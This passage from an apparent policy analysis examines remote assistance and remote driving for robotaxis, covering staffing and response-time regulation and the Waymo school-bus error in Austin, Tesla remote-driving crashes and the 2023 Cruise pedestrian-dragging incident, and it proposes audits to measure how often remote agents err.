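A fixed ratio is easy to check and protects against surges. With one operator for every three cars, the 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout would have had about 276 operators. Even if every car had asked for help at once, and each request had taken 30 seconds, the last car would have had an answer in about a minute and a half. But a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 operators on duty and about 5,000 on the payroll, and most of them would be idle on a normal day. Idleness is itself a problem if the operators' job is to watch for rare failures. The ratio also requires the same staffing for a car that asks for help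 every ten minutes as for one that asks once a week.

Germany and the UK regulate remote operation without fixing the number of vehicles per operator. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle remotely. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody on board is in charge, and leaves much of the detail to regulations.

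The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Some states require a remote operator when a company tests cars with nobody inside, and California was among the first. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the blackout showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operators. After the July jam, San Francisco's mayor wrote to the state asking for tighter rules, KQED reported. The city can't set them itself because state agencies hold most of the authority over robotaxis.

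California has instead begun to regulate response times. Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. The law limits a delay that matters to fire crews and lets companies decide how many people to hire. However, it covers only the phone line, so a company could meet the limit and still leave a car in the road while the person who answered waits in the queue for a remote agent.

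The Public Utilities Commission has also considered a standard for how quickly customer support must reach passengers. Waymo opposes one, arguing that staffing and response times will change as fleets grow and cars can handle more problems alone. This is a fair objection to a rule on staff numbers but a weaker one to a limit on waiting times, which a company could meet with either better software or more staff. For remote assistance, the most informative figure would be how long the slowest 1% of requests wait, recorded separately for ordinary days and emergencies. California already requires companies to report the number of stops lasting two minutes or more each quarter, but Waymo still claims that its figures are confidential.

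## Violations and crashes in which remote help played a part

Remote agents can give wrong answers even when they respond within seconds. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after an agent gave it false information. Tesla's remote drivers have driven vehicles into a fence, a barricade and a tree stump. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi began dragging an injured pedestrian along the road before any remote worker could have stopped it. More remote staff would probably not have prevented any of these incidents.

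### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers going either way had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The sequence below comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

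An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

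The software had chosen the safe action, but a person's answer reversed it. The same may have happened in the San Francisco case described earlier, in which a remote assistant told a robotaxi that a red light was green.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the delay is normally a fraction of a second and the Waymo had waited while four cars went by. The first three passed between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have blocked the agent's view. The agent might also have seen several drivers ignore the bus and assumed its signals were off.

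The question's wording may also have contributed. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so an agent who was wrong about either would have answered "No". Two separate questions would at least have shown which mistake the agent made.

### Why the car accepted the answer

Markey's office says the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. It does, although Waymo wrote only that its software "can" reject suggestions, not that it always rejects bad ones.

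The car had requested help determining whether the signals were on, so it had no high-confidence estimate of its own to check against the agent's answer.

The software could still have given the agent's answer less weight. As an invented example, suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on before asking, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are on. If passing a loading bus is at least ten times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay where it is. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an agent's answer against its own estimate.

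A second agent would help if the two made independent errors. With the same figures, two "No" answers would leave about a 0.4% chance that the signals are on. But both agents would be watching the same video, so a car blocking the view could mislead them both.

Waymo could instead let remote agents make a car more cautious around school buses, but never less. A car that had stopped for a bus would then wait until its own sensors detected that the signals were off or the bus had left. This would cause some long waits behind parked buses and block a few streets, but that seems worthwhile to protect children boarding a bus.

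The car's collision avoidance presumably still worked as it passed the bus, so it might have braked for a child it detected. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake.

### The recall and the violations after it

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, for a fault that had no obvious connection to remote agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road.

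| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus, then continues past its stop arm |
| October | Engineers identify the fault |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which it said had caused no collisions. The company did not mention remote assistance when it described the fault or the correction.

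According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend its service and said its recent corrections were sufficient. The 12 January case came about eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the corrections.

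On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether an earlier remedy worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the remedy, but it is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The correction may have had some effect even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, so a longer period afterwards could contain more incidents even at a lower rate. But if the correction had fully solved the problem, there should have been hardly any later incidents.

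Wrong answers from agents could explain some of the later incidents. The recall changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying put, but it would not stop a car from moving after an agent said that the bus had no active signals. So far, though, NTSB has publicly linked only the January case to an agent's answer, and software faults could account for all the others. NTSB is also investigating an incident two days after the January case, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but its preliminary report doesn't mention an agent in that incident.

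In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent before the January case, NHTSA asked Waymo when each car had requested help and for video of any remote involvement. It also asked what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and how Waymo designs and changes the agents' interface. With those records, investigators could tell which cars never requested help and which requested it and got a wrong answer.

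### Three Tesla crashes under remote driving

A remote driver's mistakes can directly affect how the vehicle moves. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three crashes, based on Tesla's reports to the regulator.

| Date and place | Why the operator got involved | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The automation would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
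| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor wanted help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| May 2026, Houston (reported in July) | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph (3 km/h) |

Neither car in the Austin crashes had passengers, only a safety monitor, according to Engadget. The Houston crash caused only property damage.

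All three speeds were within Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, which probably kept the damage small but did not prevent the collisions. A car braking from 9 mph at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 1.4 metres, and a total delay of 300 milliseconds would add another 1.2 metres. An operator who saw the barricade from a few metres away should therefore have been able to stop. This suggests that the operator misjudged the distance or didn't notice the obstacle. The students who kept hitting things on a 40-metre course in the field test described earlier may have had similar trouble.

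The Houston crash is a weaker example of bad driving. Tesla says the stump was hidden, and a person in the driver's seat might have missed it too. Tesla also says the car "entered a grassy slope" while the automation "was being supported remotely", which leaves unclear who was steering when it left the road. The operator hit the stump afterwards, while trying to recover the car.

Keeping the car's own obstacle detection running during remote driving could give better protection than a speed limit, because the software could block any command to drive into a fence. Since some detected obstacles aren't real, as a compromise the operator could override the software, but only at walking pace and after confirming that nothing is there.

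Tesla files crash reports only when there is a crash, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek observes. Tesla hasn't disclosed the total number of remote drives, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Three crashes would be a rate of 1% in 300 drives or 0.01% in 30,000, and either rate is possible.

### Cruise and the request that came too late

In Austin and Houston, a remote worker had a chance to help before anything went wrong. There was little time for that in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, because the critical decision was made almost as soon as the car stopped.

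A woman was crossing against the signal in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' timelines.

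| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
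| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The car was stationary for a twentieth of a second, which left no time for a person to look at the scene or answer a question. Because the software had misjudged the collision, it carried out its normal manoeuvre for reaching a minimal risk condition. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car.

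An operator who connected 5 seconds after the impact might have had a button that stopped the car. With a reaction time of 2.7 seconds, the average for drivers in simulators, the operator would have pressed it at 7.7 seconds. By then the car was already slowing and was about a second from stopping. An operator could have shortened the dragging slightly at best, unless the connection came well before 5 seconds.

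The operator would have mattered more if the wheel had not slipped, because Cruise's software could look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet (30 metres). At 12 km/h, the car's top speed while it dragged the pedestrian, the remaining 24 metres would have taken about 7 more seconds, and a quick operator could have spared her most of that distance.

What the remote staff understood is uncertain, and Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one of them described the woman being thrown onto the bonnet and said, "You could see and hear the bumps". A colleague noticed that the car had already begun to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed neither person because one declined and the other did not reply, according to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

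Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite support that, because a person could have seen the woman land on the bonnet and the car pull over without realising she was underneath.

According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which the car was designed to pull over. If a human agent made that classification, it cannot be why the car moved, because the car started moving before any agent could have classified the crash. The notes may instead refer to a classification by the software, or to a label that staff applied afterwards.

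Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote operator's permission to move again, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and stayed put to investigate. Stopping can be dangerous on a fast road, but on a city street with a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit, a pause of even 30 seconds would have been much safer than moving blindly.

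At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, a Cruise engineer used data from the remote centre to work out that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, and told colleagues. If the centre had reported the movement at once, Cruise's leaders could have known about it before they issued their first public statement.

### What the operators say

In its replies about school buses, Waymo mainly cites how many encounters go well. Education Week (2026) quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States. This national weekly figure can't be compared directly with 19 violations in one district. Peña's statement also doesn't include how often the cars asked an agent about a bus, or how often the agent was right.

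Waymo says that its cars have received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody notices the violation and reports it.

Waymo has also claimed that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, so doing better than human drivers may not be a high standard. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Neither claim is reliable unless we know how many stopped buses each group met and how many of its violations went unseen.

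Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the San Francisco crash an extremely rare "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided not to ground the fleet while engineers worked on a fix, citing the fleet's overall safety record. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, partly because of how the company had described the crash. Cruise had told reporters that the car stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so after senior staff learned otherwise.

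### What the reports leave out

The Austin case is public largely because the school bus had cameras. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry automatic enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the violation. If a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a closed lane on an empty street, there would probably be no public record of it. Without a collision, neither that error nor the Austin case would appear in federal crash reports.

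Even after a crash, the remote worker's part can be hard to find. Of its three crashes, Tesla marked only the one in Houston as remotely operated in the data field for driver type. A search of that field would have missed the other two, and the written accounts that revealed the remote workers' part in them were confidential until May 2026.

Successful sessions are missing as well. Remote agents may have stopped hundreds of cars from passing school buses by answering "Yes", and remote drivers may have moved thousands of cars out of dangerous positions without damage. Because companies don't disclose how often cars request help, outsiders can't calculate an error rate for either kind of worker. They also can't tell whether advice causes fewer accidents than remote driving, since one publicly known violation at Waymo and three crashes at Tesla could come from very different numbers of sessions.

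An independent audit could fill some of this gap without requiring companies to publish every session. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo's remote programme provides some evidence about the programme's procedures, but following an industry code of practice doesn't show how often agents are right, and the audit took place before the Austin error.

In the outside reports on Cruise, Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators and left the safety of its operations to engineers, while Exponent investigated the causes of a single crash. Neither set out to audit remote assistance. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Its report was hardly a whitewash, though, since the firm had access to more than 205,000 documents and harshly criticised Cruise's leaders.

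To measure how often remote assistants answer wrongly, an auditor would have to take a random sample of sessions, including uneventful ones, and check each answer against the full recording. If 30,000 answers to safety-related questions contained no errors, the true error rate would very likely be below 1 in 10,000. An auditor could also mix recorded scenes with known answers into the real requests, as airports do with fictitious weapons in X-ray images. A good first test would be a scene in which traffic passes a school bus with its stop arms out.
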